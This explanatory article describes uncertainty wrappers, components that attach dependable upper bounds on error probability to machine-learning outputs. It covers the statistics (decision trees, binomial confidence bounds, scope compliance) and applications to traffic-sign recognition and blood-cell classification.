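# Uncertainty wrappers: bounding the error probability of machine-learning components at runtime

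## What is an uncertainty wrapper?

An uncertainty wrapper is a software component that surrounds a trained machine-learning model and attaches to each output an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. It treats the model as a black box, so it needs the model's outputs but not knowledge of how the model produces them. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, have developed the approach since 2018, mainly for models that interpret camera images in vehicles.

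Such a component is needed because these models learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by developers, as conventional software does. For a traffic-sign model, nobody can specify the correct answer for every possible combination of pixels. Bandyszak, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* that some uncertainty therefore remains in the model's outputs.

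The running example is a car that wants to join a platoon, a column of vehicles that coordinate their driving by exchanging messages. The car has to keep to the current speed limit, and its camera model outputs "speed limit 50". The control software could adopt that figure, compare it with a map, or slow the car down until the camera has taken more images. The sensible choice depends on the probability that this particular output is wrong, given the road and the weather.

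### Why an average error rate is too coarse

The simplest estimate is the model's error rate on a set of test images, applied to every output. As an invented example, suppose a test set has 9,000 images taken in clear weather and 1,000 taken in heavy rain, and the model misreads 20 of the first group and 80 of the second. The average error rate is 1%, but the rate is about 0.2% in clear weather and 8% in heavy rain. If a car uses the 1% figure in all weather, it will be too cautious on most days and not nearly cautious enough in heavy rain.

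A system that is accurate on average can be much less accurate in particular situations, as speed-limit displays in production cars show. The European Union requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which gets speed limits from a camera that reads signs, from GPS-based data, or from both. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven in a test. In 2026 the British safety organisation Thatcham Research drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles and also recorded whether each displayed the right limit at the moments when the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports that the MG ZS was right over 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the changes. The corresponding figures were nearly 98% and 82.6% for the Tesla Model Y, and 98.39% and 90.3% for the BMW i5.

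These figures are error rates for whole systems, including map data, not for a camera model alone. They also count different things, miles in one case and events in the other. A driver needs the display most when the limit changes, but the approval figure gives those moments little weight. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Thatcham's engineers found that the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with LED signs. If engineers can name and measure such circumstances, they can estimate a separate error rate for each.

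### Why a confidence score is not an error probability

Most image classifiers already produce a number that looks like the answer. For each possible sign the network computes a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these scores becomes the model's confidence in its output. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), such scores obey the basic axioms of probability but are not guaranteed to be calibrated. If they were calibrated, about 94% of the outputs with a score of 0.94 would be correct.

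A model's confidence is only loosely connected to its error rate. For example, raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three signs give the first sign a confidence of about 94%. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence to 99.7% but leaves the ranking, and therefore the output, unchanged. The model makes the same errors in both cases, so at most one of the two numbers can match its error rate.

In practice, a network's scores often imply a lower error probability than the error rate observed, which is the dangerous kind of mismatch. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with establishing that modern high-accuracy networks are systematically overconfident in this way. The extent depends on the type of network. Minderer and colleagues found that vision transformers, a newer design for image recognition, were better calibrated than the older convolutional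 networks. According to *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), one cause of overconfidence is that the scores come from the training data, the same examples the developers used to fit the model.

Developers can correct much of this afterwards. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by one constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on separate labelled data. But calibration can disappear when conditions change. A recalibrated score also leaves out any relevant information that was not part of the model's input, as Jöckel and colleagues note.

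### Failure mode, scope and dependable estimate

The wrapper literature replaces the word "confidence" with several narrower terms. A failure mode is the specific kind of error being counted. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), the failure mode is that the model outputs a different sign from the one in the image, such as "stop" for a speed limit. Uncertainty is the probability *u* that an output shows the stated failure mode, and certainty is 1 − *u*. These numbers have no clear meaning unless the failure mode is stated. For example, a low probability of confusing one sign with another does not imply that the camera system has noticed every sign along the road.

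One output is not enough to check such a probability, because it is either right or wrong. Kläs (2018) explains in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* that one can judge uncertainty estimates only over a set of outputs, by comparing them with the errors that occurred. An uncertainty of 0.2% therefore means that, among many outputs in comparable situations, about two in a thousand would be wrong.

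Such a claim needs a stated population, called the target application scope, which is the set of situations for which developers built and tested the model. Kläs delimits it by time, place and subject matter, for example all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as perceived by passenger cars in 2016. A scope can include bad conditions. Groß and colleagues define theirs as a roadworthy passenger car driving in Germany at different times, including in varied weather and with a steamed-up camera lens.

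Engineers estimate *u* from a limited number of labelled cases, and another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. Wrappers therefore use an upper bound instead of a best guess. The confidence level is how often the procedure would give a bound at or above the true *u* if engineers drew the sample repeatedly. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) defines a dependable estimate as a justified upper boundary on the uncertainty at a given confidence level.

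A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, combines these terms in an example about a model intended for use in Germany. The model outputs "speed limit 50" in three situations, and the wrapper attaches a different bound each time, always at 99.99% confidence. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from tests.

| Case | Location | Rain | Upper bound on the error probability |
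|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | none | 100% |
| B | Germany | none | 0.2% |
| C | Germany | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

Each bound comes with two percentages. In case B, 0.2% is the upper limit on how often outputs of this kind are wrong. The confidence level is 99.99%, meaning that, on average, no more than one calibration sample in 10,000 would lead to a bound that is too low. It is not the probability that the sign shows 50. The user chooses the confidence level, and with the same data a higher level gives a larger, more cautious bound. Jöckel and colleagues chose 99% for a model that classifies blood cells.

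### Three sources of uncertainty

The differences between the three cases follow a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018. It divides the causes of error into model fit, input quality (which some papers call data quality) and scope compliance. Kläs and Vollmer drew these causes as the layers of an onion, with model fit at the core and each outer layer adding uncertainty to the one inside it.

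Model fit covers errors caused by the limits of the trained model itself, which may have too few parameters or have been trained on too few examples. For example, a network trained on only a few pictures of a rare sign may confuse it with a similar one even when the image is sharp and well lit. Developers measure this source of uncertainty with ordinary tests and reduce it by improving the model. In case B, with dry weather and a German road, model fit accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty.

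Input quality covers the additional errors caused by degraded input. Rain, low sun behind the sign or dirt on the lens can make a "50" hard to tell from an "80". Kläs defines this source as the uncertainty observed in a situation minus the part that model fit explains. Rain is the only difference between cases B and C, and the bound for case C is more than eight times as high. To estimate this source, engineers have to find out how the error rate changes with the weather, the light and the state of the camera.

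Scope compliance concerns whether the vehicle is still inside the target application scope. In case A, it is outside, because developers tested the model on German signs and it has no tested error rate on American roads. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, assume the worst case, in which outputs outside the scope are never correct. This assumption makes the bound in case A 100%. The 100% reflects a lack of evidence rather than a measured failure rate, and the model might in fact read many New York signs correctly.

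A car can leave the model's scope while staying in Germany, because traffic signs change. Kläs reports that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017, so a model whose scope was the signs of 2016 was partly out of date a year later. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. A GPS check would not detect it, because GPS only measures the car's location.

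The borders between the three sources depend partly on engineers' choices. If a model fails in rain, one can attribute the failure to the rain or to having too few rainy images in the training data, and more such images might well reduce the error. The classification is useful because the sources require different activities. Model fit requires testing, input quality requires measuring the current conditions, and scope compliance requires monitoring the boundaries of use.

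Much of the wider machine-learning literature instead divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is attributed to chance or noise that more training data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty is attributed to a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce. This division isn't clear-cut either. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce even the supposedly irreducible aleatoric uncertainty, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers have given both terms several conflicting meanings.

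### Estimating uncertainty inside or outside the model

A designer can estimate the uncertainty of each output in two ways. With in-model estimation, the model that recognises the sign also estimates the uncertainty. Softmax scores are the simplest example, while Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks are more elaborate. With outside-model estimation, a separate component estimates the uncertainty. Gerber and colleagues describe this as an instance of separation of concerns, the software-engineering principle of giving each component one task.

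Kläs made the main argument for separation in 2018, before the first paper on wrappers. Recognising an object and judging whether the recognition is reliable require different information. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a model decide whether a sign shows 50 or 80, but it indicates that either answer is more likely to be wrong. Many training methods discard inputs that do not improve the classification, because keeping them makes the model more sensitive to chance patterns in the training data. A good uncertainty estimate may need those discarded inputs.

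The argument describes a tendency and does not prove that a single model must fail. Kläs mentions the alternative of training one model for both objectives. A network may also produce lower scores for blurred images without being trained to do so. The case for separation is strongest when the relevant facts are not in the image. For example, a close-up of a sign may not show which country the car is in, but the GPS signal does.

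In the architecture that Bandyszak and colleagues describe, the wrapper receives more data than the wrapped model. One branch of the wrapper uses the GPS position to estimate the probability that the car is outside the target application scope. The other feeds the rain sensor's signal and other measurable properties of the situation, called quality factors, into a decision tree. The tree sorts situations into groups with similar error rates, and each group has its own error bound. The wrapper combines both results into one dependable estimate.

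Bandyszak and colleagues see further advantages. The estimates do not depend on the data used to train the model, which removes one cause of overconfidence. Developers can add a wrapper to an existing model without changing it. Safety experts can also read a decision tree and object if, for instance, it treats heavy rain as harmless, which they can hardly do with the inside of a neural network. The first advantage is not exclusive to wrappers, since temperature scaling also uses separate data. Wrappers require additional data and work. Engineers need labelled cases that represent the whole target application scope, preferably with a record of the rain, dirt or glare in each, and many image collections lack such records.

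### Origin of the approach

Kläs and Sembach introduced the uncertainty wrapper and its mathematical foundation in 2019 at SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety and reliability of computer systems. The work was part of CrESt, a project on collaborative embedded systems with funding from the German research ministry. A framework for building wrappers followed in 2020. The published applications came from the automotive field until 2023, when Jöckel and colleagues applied wrappers to blood-cell analysis. In January 2024, DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, became publicly available. According to Fraunhofer IESE, it uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification. He is also an author of all twelve papers that the institute lists on the subject for 2018 to 2023, so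 much of the published evidence on wrappers comes from the people who developed them.

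## How does a wrapper calculate a bound on the error probability?

Engineers do nearly all of the calculation before the car is on the road. They sort labelled cases into groups, count the errors in each group and convert each count into an upper bound. During the drive, the wrapper only looks up the bound for the current situation and adjusts it for scope compliance. The equations come from Kläs and Sembach, and later papers describe how to form the groups.

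### The path of one input

Suppose the car from the platooning example passes a speed-limit sign on a dry road in Germany. Kläs and Sembach use the word "case" for such a situation, with one car at one time and place. The input is everything the car measures in that case, including the camera image and the signals from the rain sensor, GPS receiver and speedometer. The wrapped model uses only the image and outputs "speed limit 50".

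The architecture in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* divides the wrapper's work among four parts. In an invented example, they might produce these results:

| Part | Receives | Produces | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality model | sensor signals, image | quality factors | rain 0 mm per hour, no low sun |
| Quality impact model | quality factors, output of the wrapped model | u_quality, the error bound inside the scope | 0.69% |
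| Scope model | GPS position, speed | result of each scope check | in Germany: yes; at most 200 km/h: yes |
| Scope compliance model | results of the scope checks | u_scope, the probability of being outside the scope | 0.5% |

Finally, the wrapper combines the two percentages into an upper bound on the error probability, here about 1.2%. The control software receives this bound along with the output "speed limit 50".

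The quality model and the scope model only take measurements. The rain factor, for example, can come from a rain sensor or, as Gerber and colleagues point out, from a second neural network that detects rain in the image. The wrapper does the statistical work in the quality impact model, which is a decision tree, and in combining that model's output with the scope figure.

### Growing the tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as whether the rain exceeds 2 mm per hour. The comparisons lead from a starting point, the root, to one of several leaves. Wrapper developers build the tree with CART ("classification and regression trees"), an algorithm that Breiman and colleagues published in 1984.

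CART builds the tree from cases with known answers. Each case records the quality factors and whether the wrapped model's output was correct. The tree learns to predict whether the output is correct, not which type of sign is shown.

To choose a split, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. Groß and colleagues used the Gini index, which for a group with error rate p is

G = 2p(1 − p)

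The index is zero if all outputs in the group are correct or all are wrong, and highest at an error rate of 50%. For every factor and every possible threshold, CART calculates the average index of the two resulting groups, weighted by size. It keeps the split with the lowest average.

The invented test set of 10,000 images with 100 errors has an index of 0.0198. Splitting it by weather gives 9,000 clear images with 20 errors (index 0.0044) and 1,000 images in heavy rain with 80 errors (index 0.1472), which lowers the weighted average to 0.0187. If the error rate is 1% on both weekdays and weekends, splitting by day leaves the index at 0.0198. CART therefore splits by weather. The error rates of the two weather groups differ by a factor of 36, although the index drops only slightly because most outputs were correct to begin with.

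The algorithm then splits each new group in the same way until it reaches a limit. Groß and colleagues allowed eight levels of splits, so their tree could have at most 256 leaves. Finding the leaf for a case takes no more than eight comparisons and therefore very little computing time.

Gerber and colleagues show a small tree for a model that detects pedestrians in camera images. The model is wrong in about 28% of all cases. The first split produces one group with an error rate of 13% and another with 46%. Two more levels of splits produce eight leaves, with error rates from 5% to 93%.

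The cases used to grow the tree do not have to reflect normal driving. Heavy fog, for example, may be so rare that a representative sample contains too few examples for the algorithm to find a useful threshold. Gerber and colleagues therefore varied the weather uniformly in the simulated drives they used to grow their trees. Groß and colleagues added nine kinds of image defect, including rain, darkness and dirt on the lens, to their training images at low, medium and high intensity. Such samples help the algorithm find the borders between the leaves, but their error rates are not those of real traffic.

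### Separate bounds for different outputs

The quality impact model also takes the wrapped model's output as an input, because the wrapped model can be much more reliable when it gives one answer than another. Kläs and Sembach give the example of a component that decides whether a sign is a stop sign. Most signs are not stop signs, so a single error rate would mostly reflect how reliable the component is on the easier answer, "not a stop sign".

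In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 signs are stop signs. The component misses 50 of them and wrongly reports a stop sign for 99 of the other 99,000 signs, so it makes 149 errors, a rate of 0.15%. But 99 of its 1,049 "stop sign" reports are wrong, which is 9.4%, compared with only 0.05% of its "not a stop sign" reports. The 9.4% is the relevant error rate when a car brakes for a reported stop sign, and the 0.05% is relevant when it drives on because none was reported.

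Jöckel and colleagues tried two ways of making this distinction for blood cells. They either added the model's output to the tree's quality factors or grew one tree for cells that the model assigned to the target type and another for the rest. With the first method, CART may not use the output if other factors separate the cases better. Using two trees guarantees the distinction and lets the factors and thresholds differ for each kind of answer, but each tree is built from fewer cases.

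### Pruning and calibration on fresh data

A finished tree contains an error rate for every leaf, but those rates are too optimistic in some leaves and too pessimistic in others, because CART searches many possible groups for ones with unusual error rates, and some are unusual only by chance. Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time in all conditions. A randomly chosen group of 50 cases then has a 61% chance of containing no errors. An algorithm that looks for error-free groups will find many of them, though none is safer than the others.

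Engineers therefore keep the structure of the tree and discard its error rates. They send a second set of labelled cases, the calibration data, through the tree and count the cases and errors in each leaf. They did not use these cases to choose the splits, so a leaf that had a low error rate by chance in the first set gets no advantage. Kläs and Sembach also warn against reusing the wrapped model's training data.

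Unlike the data for growing the tree, the calibration data must represent the target application scope. If heavy rain makes up 3% of driving time, it should make up about 3% of the calibration cases. The proportions matter even within a leaf, because a leaf for "rain above 2 mm per hour" contains both showers and cloudbursts, and its error rate depends on the mixture. Gerber and colleagues drew the simulated weather for calibration from ten years of German weather records. Groß and colleagues drew from 2.7 million realistic combinations of weather and street location.

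Some leaves receive too few calibration cases to support a useful bound. Engineers prune these leaves by removing the last split and merging the groups on either side of it. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration cases per leaf. Jöckel and colleagues required 200 for the model that recognises lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and 50 for the models that recognise three subtypes. A merged leaf has more cases but covers more varied situations, and its bound is an average over them. Pruning by the number of cases does not reintroduce the optimism of the first step, provided engineers choose which leaves to prune without looking at their error counts.

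### The upper bound for one leaf

Let u be the true error probability in a leaf, which is the model's error rate over all situations within the scope that the tree would assign to that leaf. Engineers do not know u. They know only that the model was wrong in k of the leaf's n calibration cases.

If the cases are independent and representative, which real driving data can fail to be, the number of errors K follows the binomial distribution. The probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

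P(K ≤ k | u) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. This probability falls as u rises, because a model that is often wrong rarely produces so few errors. For a confidence level CL, the upper bound U is the value at which the probability has fallen to 1 − CL:

P(K ≤ k | U) = 1 − CL

At 99.9% confidence, engineers report U, the highest error probability they can't rule out. If the true error probability were above U, fewer than one calibration sample in a thousand would contain as few as the k errors observed. The bound is too low only if the calibration sample contains unusually few errors, which happens in at most one sample in a thousand.

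For a leaf without errors, only the first term of the sum remains, and one can solve the equation directly:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 1 − CL

U = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)

If a model makes no errors, the upper bound on its error probability at 99.9% confidence is about 3.4% after 200 cases and 0.69% after 1,000. The bound is never zero, because a model with a small error probability can easily make no errors in 1,000 cases. For a large number n of error-free cases, the bound is close to 6.9/n, so halving it requires about twice as many error-free cases.

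Raising the confidence level increases the bound relatively little. With 1,000 error-free cases, the bound is 0.46% at 99% confidence, 0.69% at 99.9% and 0.92% at 99.99%. Going from 99% to 99.99% makes a misleading sample a hundred times less likely but only doubles the bound.

The formula also determines how much data a given bound requires. In the poster by Kläs and Jöckel, the bound for a dry German road is 0.2% at 99.99% confidence. That bound requires a leaf with about 4,600 calibration cases if none are errors, and more if some are. The minimum leaf sizes limit how low the bounds of the smallest leaves can be. At the 99% confidence that Jöckel and colleagues chose, a leaf with 50 cases cannot have a bound below 8.8%, however good the model is.

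### Which interval did the 2019 paper use?

The bound defined by the binomial sum is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which its two inventors published in 1934. Kläs and Sembach used a different formula as their example, the Wilson interval. They also calculated in the opposite direction, with a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct. Subtracting that bound from one gives an upper bound on the error probability. In its standard form, with the observed error rate p̂ = k/n, the Wilson bound is

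U = [p̂ + z²/(2n) + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The number z comes from the normal distribution and is about 3.09 at 99.9% confidence. Kläs and Sembach did not prescribe this interval and referred readers to a published comparison of the alternatives.

At 99.9% confidence, the two formulas give these one-sided bounds:

| Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Clopper-Pearson bound | Wilson bound |
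|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.69% | 0.95% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.76% | 0.77% |

The last three rows have the same observed error rate, but the bound is nine times that rate with 200 cases and about one and a half times with 10,000. The choice of formula affects the bound less than the amount of data does, and in large leaves the formulas give almost the same bound.

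The Wilson bound is more cautious in every row, but it is an approximation, so its stated confidence is not guaranteed. It replaces the lopsided binomial distribution with a symmetrical bell curve, which makes the bound higher than necessary when errors are rare and too low when they are very common. For a leaf with 200 cases in which the model is wrong 99.96% of the time, the Wilson bound at 99.9% confidence would be too low in about 8% of samples instead of 0.1%. The practical harm is small because a car could not use the outputs in such a leaf anyway.

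Clopper-Pearson is an exact interval, meaning that it misses the true error probability no more often than the confidence level allows. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), it is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulatory authorities require exact intervals. The bound is often somewhat higher than it needs to be, because errors come in whole numbers and the formula cannot match the chosen confidence level exactly. For a safety argument that states a confidence of 99.9%, the exact bound is easier to defend than an approximate one.

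### Jumps between neighbouring leaves

All cases in a leaf receive the same bound, and the bound can change abruptly at the border to the next leaf. In the pedestrian example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimate is 16% for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43% at 11.451 metres, although nothing about the camera changes within that millimetre. Both estimates can be correct as averages over their leaves, but a control system that brakes above 30% would alternate between braking and not braking if the measured distance fluctuated slightly around the border.

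Gerber and colleagues tested five methods that smooth these jumps by averaging over several trees or over several leaves of one tree. In one of their examples, a pedestrian at 8.76 metres belongs half to a leaf with 38% and a quarter each to leaves with 8% and 24%, which gives

0.5 × 38% + 0.25 × 8% + 0.25 × 24% = 27%

The transitions became smoother, but all five methods tended to underestimate the error probability, while the ordinary tree showed almost no such overconfidence. The binomial argument does not cover such an average, because the average no longer belongs to a group of cases whose errors engineers have counted.

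### Adding the probability of being outside the scope

The leaf bound applies only inside the target application scope, because all calibration cases come from there. To extend it, Kläs and Sembach consider the set of all possible cases, "the whole universe", and divide it into cases inside and outside the scope. By the law of total probability,

P(correct) = P(correct | inside) × P(inside) + P(correct | outside) × P(outside)

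The first product contains quantities that the wrapper can estimate. P(correct | inside) is at least 1 − u_quality, and P(inside) is 1 − u_scope. In the second product, P(correct | outside) is unknown, and Kläs and Sembach set it to zero. The probability of a correct output is then at least (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope), and the error probability is at most

u = 1 − (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope)

The worst-case assumption that every output outside the scope is wrong adds at most u_scope to the bound. If the car is outside the scope in 0.5% of cases, the bound rises by no more than half a percentage point, even if the model would have read most of the signs in those cases correctly.

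The two terms can be multiplied even if errors and scope violations are not independent, but u_scope must apply to the same group of cases as u_quality. Suppose temporary signs at roadworks are outside the scope and the model usually reports them as "speed limit 50". These signs would then be more common among "speed limit 50" outputs than among all outputs, so an average u_scope for all driving would be too low for this output.

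The value of u_scope starts with simple checks. In the example by Kläs and Sembach, s₁ is 1 if the GPS position is in Germany and 0 otherwise, and s₂ is 1 if the speed is at most 200 km/h. The product of all such checks is 1 only if the case passes every one of them. But a car can pass both checks and still be outside the scope, for instance because it is not roadworthy. Kläs and Sembach therefore subtract a correction term e for everything that the checks miss:

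1 − u_scope = s₁ × s₂ × … × sᵣ − e

If all checks succeed, u_scope equals e. If one fails, the product is zero, e must also be zero, and the combined bound is 100% whatever the leaf's value, which is why the car in New York gets 100%. Other scope models give values between these extremes. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) derive a continuous score from the statistical distance between recent inputs and the training data, and propose using it in wrappers.

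### A complete calculation

The car on the dry German road reaches a leaf for "no rain, no low sun" and the output "speed limit 50". During calibration, this leaf received 1,000 cases and no errors. At 99.9% confidence, its bound is

u_quality = 1 − 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.69%

The GPS position and the speed pass their checks. Experts have estimated that at most 0.5% of the cases that pass are nevertheless outside the scope, so e and u_scope are both 0.5%. The combined bound is

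u = 1 − (1 − 0.0069)(1 − 0.005) = 1 − 0.9931 × 0.995 ≈ 1.2%

The same result follows from counting. Of 100,000 such cases, up to 500 are outside the scope, and the calculation treats all of them as errors. Of the 99,500 inside, up to 0.69%, or about 687, are errors. The total is at most 1,187 errors in 100,000 cases, or about 1.2%.

Kläs and Sembach state that the 99.9% confidence level applies only to the quality part of this figure, because no test data set exists from which to estimate the scope part. The 0.5% used for the scope part is an expert's judgement and has no confidence level. The result is therefore conditional. If no more than 0.5% of these cases lie outside the scope, the error probability is at most 1.2%, at 99.9% confidence. If the true share outside the scope were 3%, the formula would give about 3.7%, and more calibration data would not reveal the mistake.

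If engineers had a statistical bound on u_scope, they could attach a confidence level to the combined bound. The combined bound can fail only if the leaf's bound or the scope bound fails, so its probability of failure is at most the sum of theirs. With 99.9% confidence in the leaf's bound and 99% in the scope bound, the combined bound would hold with at least 98.9% confidence.

The scope term also counts toward the total, so the leaf's bound has to be lower than the target. If e is 0.1%, keeping the total at the poster's 0.2% requires a leaf bound of about 0.1%. At 99.99% confidence, that takes about 9,200 error-free cases instead of 4,600.

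In their experiments on traffic signs and blood cells, Groß et al. and Jöckel et al. did not test this part of the calculation. They used only data from inside the scope and built no scope compliance model, so their published bounds are leaf bounds, with u_scope equal to zero.

### Why the wrapper does not report three uncertainties

The classification lists three causes (model fit, input quality and scope compliance), but the formula has only two terms. Model fit has no separate term because the leaf error rates already include the errors it causes. If the model misreads a sharp, well-lit sign during calibration, that error counts towards the error rate of the leaf for good conditions. The error rate of the leaf for heavy rain includes errors of this kind as well as those caused by the rain. A separate term for model fit would count the same errors twice.

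The effect of input quality appears only as a difference between leaves, and its size depends on the baseline. In the invented test set, the error rate is 0.2% in clear weather, 8% in heavy rain and 1% overall. If model fit means the error rate under good conditions, the baseline is 0.2% and heavy rain adds 7.8 percentage points. Jöckel and colleagues instead associate model fit with the overall error rate, which makes the baseline 1%, so heavy rain adds 7 points and clear weather subtracts 0.8. The choice of baseline does not change the leaf bounds.

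The difference between two bounds does not isolate the effect of input quality either. Suppose the dry leaf has 5 errors in 1,000 cases and the rain leaf has 1 error in 200. The observed error rate is 0.5% in both, but the Clopper-Pearson bounds are 1.6% and 4.5%. The entire gap comes from the smaller number of rainy cases. A control system should still use 4.5% in rain, because the data do not support a lower bound. To judge whether rain harms the model, an engineer has to compare the observed rates and the sample sizes.

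In large leaves, the bound mostly reflects observed errors. Groß and colleagues built a wrapper for a system that takes a majority vote over successive images of the same sign. Its lowest bound, 0.72% at 99.9% confidence, applied to 65.9% of the cases. The calibration set had about 110,000 images, so a leaf with that share would contain roughly 72,000. If it contained no errors, its bound would be about 0.01%. Nearly all of the 0.72% therefore comes from signs that the system misread under the most favourable conditions the tree could identify. Engineers could lower the bound only by improving the model or by finding a quality factor that separates the misread signs from the others.

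## How are quality factors and scope checks chosen and measured?

A wrapper can distinguish situations only by properties that engineers have chosen to measure. In the framework for building wrappers that Kläs and Jöckel published in 2020, engineers therefore start by defining the target application scope, choosing factors that could change the error rate and deciding how to measure them. They then divide the labelled cases into separate sets, grow the tree and calibrate it.

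### From the scope to a calibrated tree

Gerber and colleagues applied the framework to YOLOv3, an existing network that draws a box around each pedestrian it finds. Their scope was a vehicle driving through a German town in all kinds of weather, with pedestrians up to 25 metres away. Based on this scope, they recorded the distance, type and image position of each pedestrian, and how much of the person was hidden. For each scene, they recorded the sun's position, cloud, rain, fog, wind and road wetness. The images came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies all these values automatically.

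Gerber and colleagues counted the network's box as correct if its intersection over union with the true box was at least 0.25. Intersection over union is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. This standard is lenient, since two boxes of equal size meet it when they share 40% of their area. A stricter standard would raise the bounds in the tree. They also left out pedestrians whose boxes lay mostly outside the image, so their bounds do not cover someone who is just stepping into view.

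Successive camera images are nearly identical, so assigning them at random would put almost the same pictures in the calibration and test sets and make the wrapper look better than it is. Gerber and colleagues put each recorded sequence entirely into one set, with about 400,000 cases for calibration and as many for testing. Groß and colleagues divided their traffic-sign images by series, each showing one approach to one sign, and used 522 series for training and 392 each for calibration and testing. In the blood-cell study, Jöckel and colleagues divided nearly seven million measurements by donor, so that all the measurements from each of the 100 donors went into the same set.

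### Where the factors come from

Engineers can take a quality factor from four kinds of source, and each has its own blind spot:

| Source | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| External sensor | rain sensor, GPS receiver | adds facts that the image lacks | measures conditions at the car, not at the sign |
| Detector run on the image | network that recognises rain | measures what the camera sees | may fail on the same images as the wrapped model |
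| Wider sample | similar cells in the same blood sample | reveals unusual cases | needs many cases at once |
| Wrapped model's output | reported sign, agreement with earlier images | can react to causes that no sensor measures | misses errors that repeat consistently |

Some of the blood-cell wrapper's quality factors depend on the other cells in the sample. A laser instrument measures about 65,000 events per blood sample, nearly all of them single cells, and records the brightness of several fluorescent markers for each. These brightness values are the simplest quality factors. Jöckel and colleagues added a density factor, which measures how crowded the region around a cell is when all the sample's cells are plotted by marker brightness. They also grouped the cells into clusters and added a homogeneity factor, which is the share of a cell's cluster that received the same label as that cell.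 If the model labels 950 of a cluster's 1,000 cells as natural killer cells and gives the other 50 one different label, the 950 each score 0.95 and the 50 each score 0.05.

Density and homogeneity adapt to each new blood sample, unlike a fixed brightness threshold. Density improved the estimates for lymphocytes, and density combined with homogeneity worked best for natural killer cells. For B cells and T cells, which the model already classified with few errors, the marker intensities were enough. A further factor, the percentile rank of each marker, did not appear to help for any cell type.

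Groß and colleagues derived four factors from the wrapped model's recent outputs for the same sign. Suppose the model has classified a sign as "50" in eight images and as "80" in two. The share of outputs that agree with the majority is 0.8, the number of images is 10, and the number of different outputs is 2. The fourth factor is the sum of the agreeing outputs' certainties, which is 7.6 if each has a certainty of 0.95. In their test, the share of agreeing outputs and the summed certainty together did as well as all four factors.

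### Adding rain to existing photographs

A wrapper meant to work in all weather needs labelled images of heavy rain, fog and dirty lenses, and developers rarely have enough of them. They can simulate the missing images, as *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) recommends for rare or dangerous scenes that are hard to collect on real roads. They can also augment real photographs, which means altering them. Adding rain to a photograph of a "50" sign doesn't change the number on the sign, so developers can keep the original label.

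Jöckel and Kläs, in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation* (2019), proposed a way to add such defects as often as they would occur within the target application scope. They began with a list of possible defects in the surroundings (darkness, snow, shadows), the sign (dirt, stickers, faded colours) and the camera (a steamed-up lens, motion blur). They then linked the defects to the circumstances that cause them. In symbols, for a driving situation *s* and a set of defects *q*,

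P(q, s | scope) = P(s | scope) × P(q | s, scope)

The procedure draws a situation by picking a time when people drive, then a place on the German road network from OpenStreetMap, and then matching weather from the German weather service's records. The situation determines which defects are possible and how strong they are. Rain and darkness therefore occur together about as often as on real roads, and snow does not occur in hot weather. Where no records exist, for instance on how dirty signs are, experts have to estimate the probabilities.

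Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández, in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, describe how to draw the defects. The amount of rain sets the number, length and thickness of the streaks, while the wind and the direction of travel set their slant. Their examples range from 11.1 mm of rain per hour in still air to 33.3 mm in a storm. For dirt, one layer specifies the colour and another the opacity α of each pixel, and the new pixel is

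α × dirt colour + (1 − α) × original pixel

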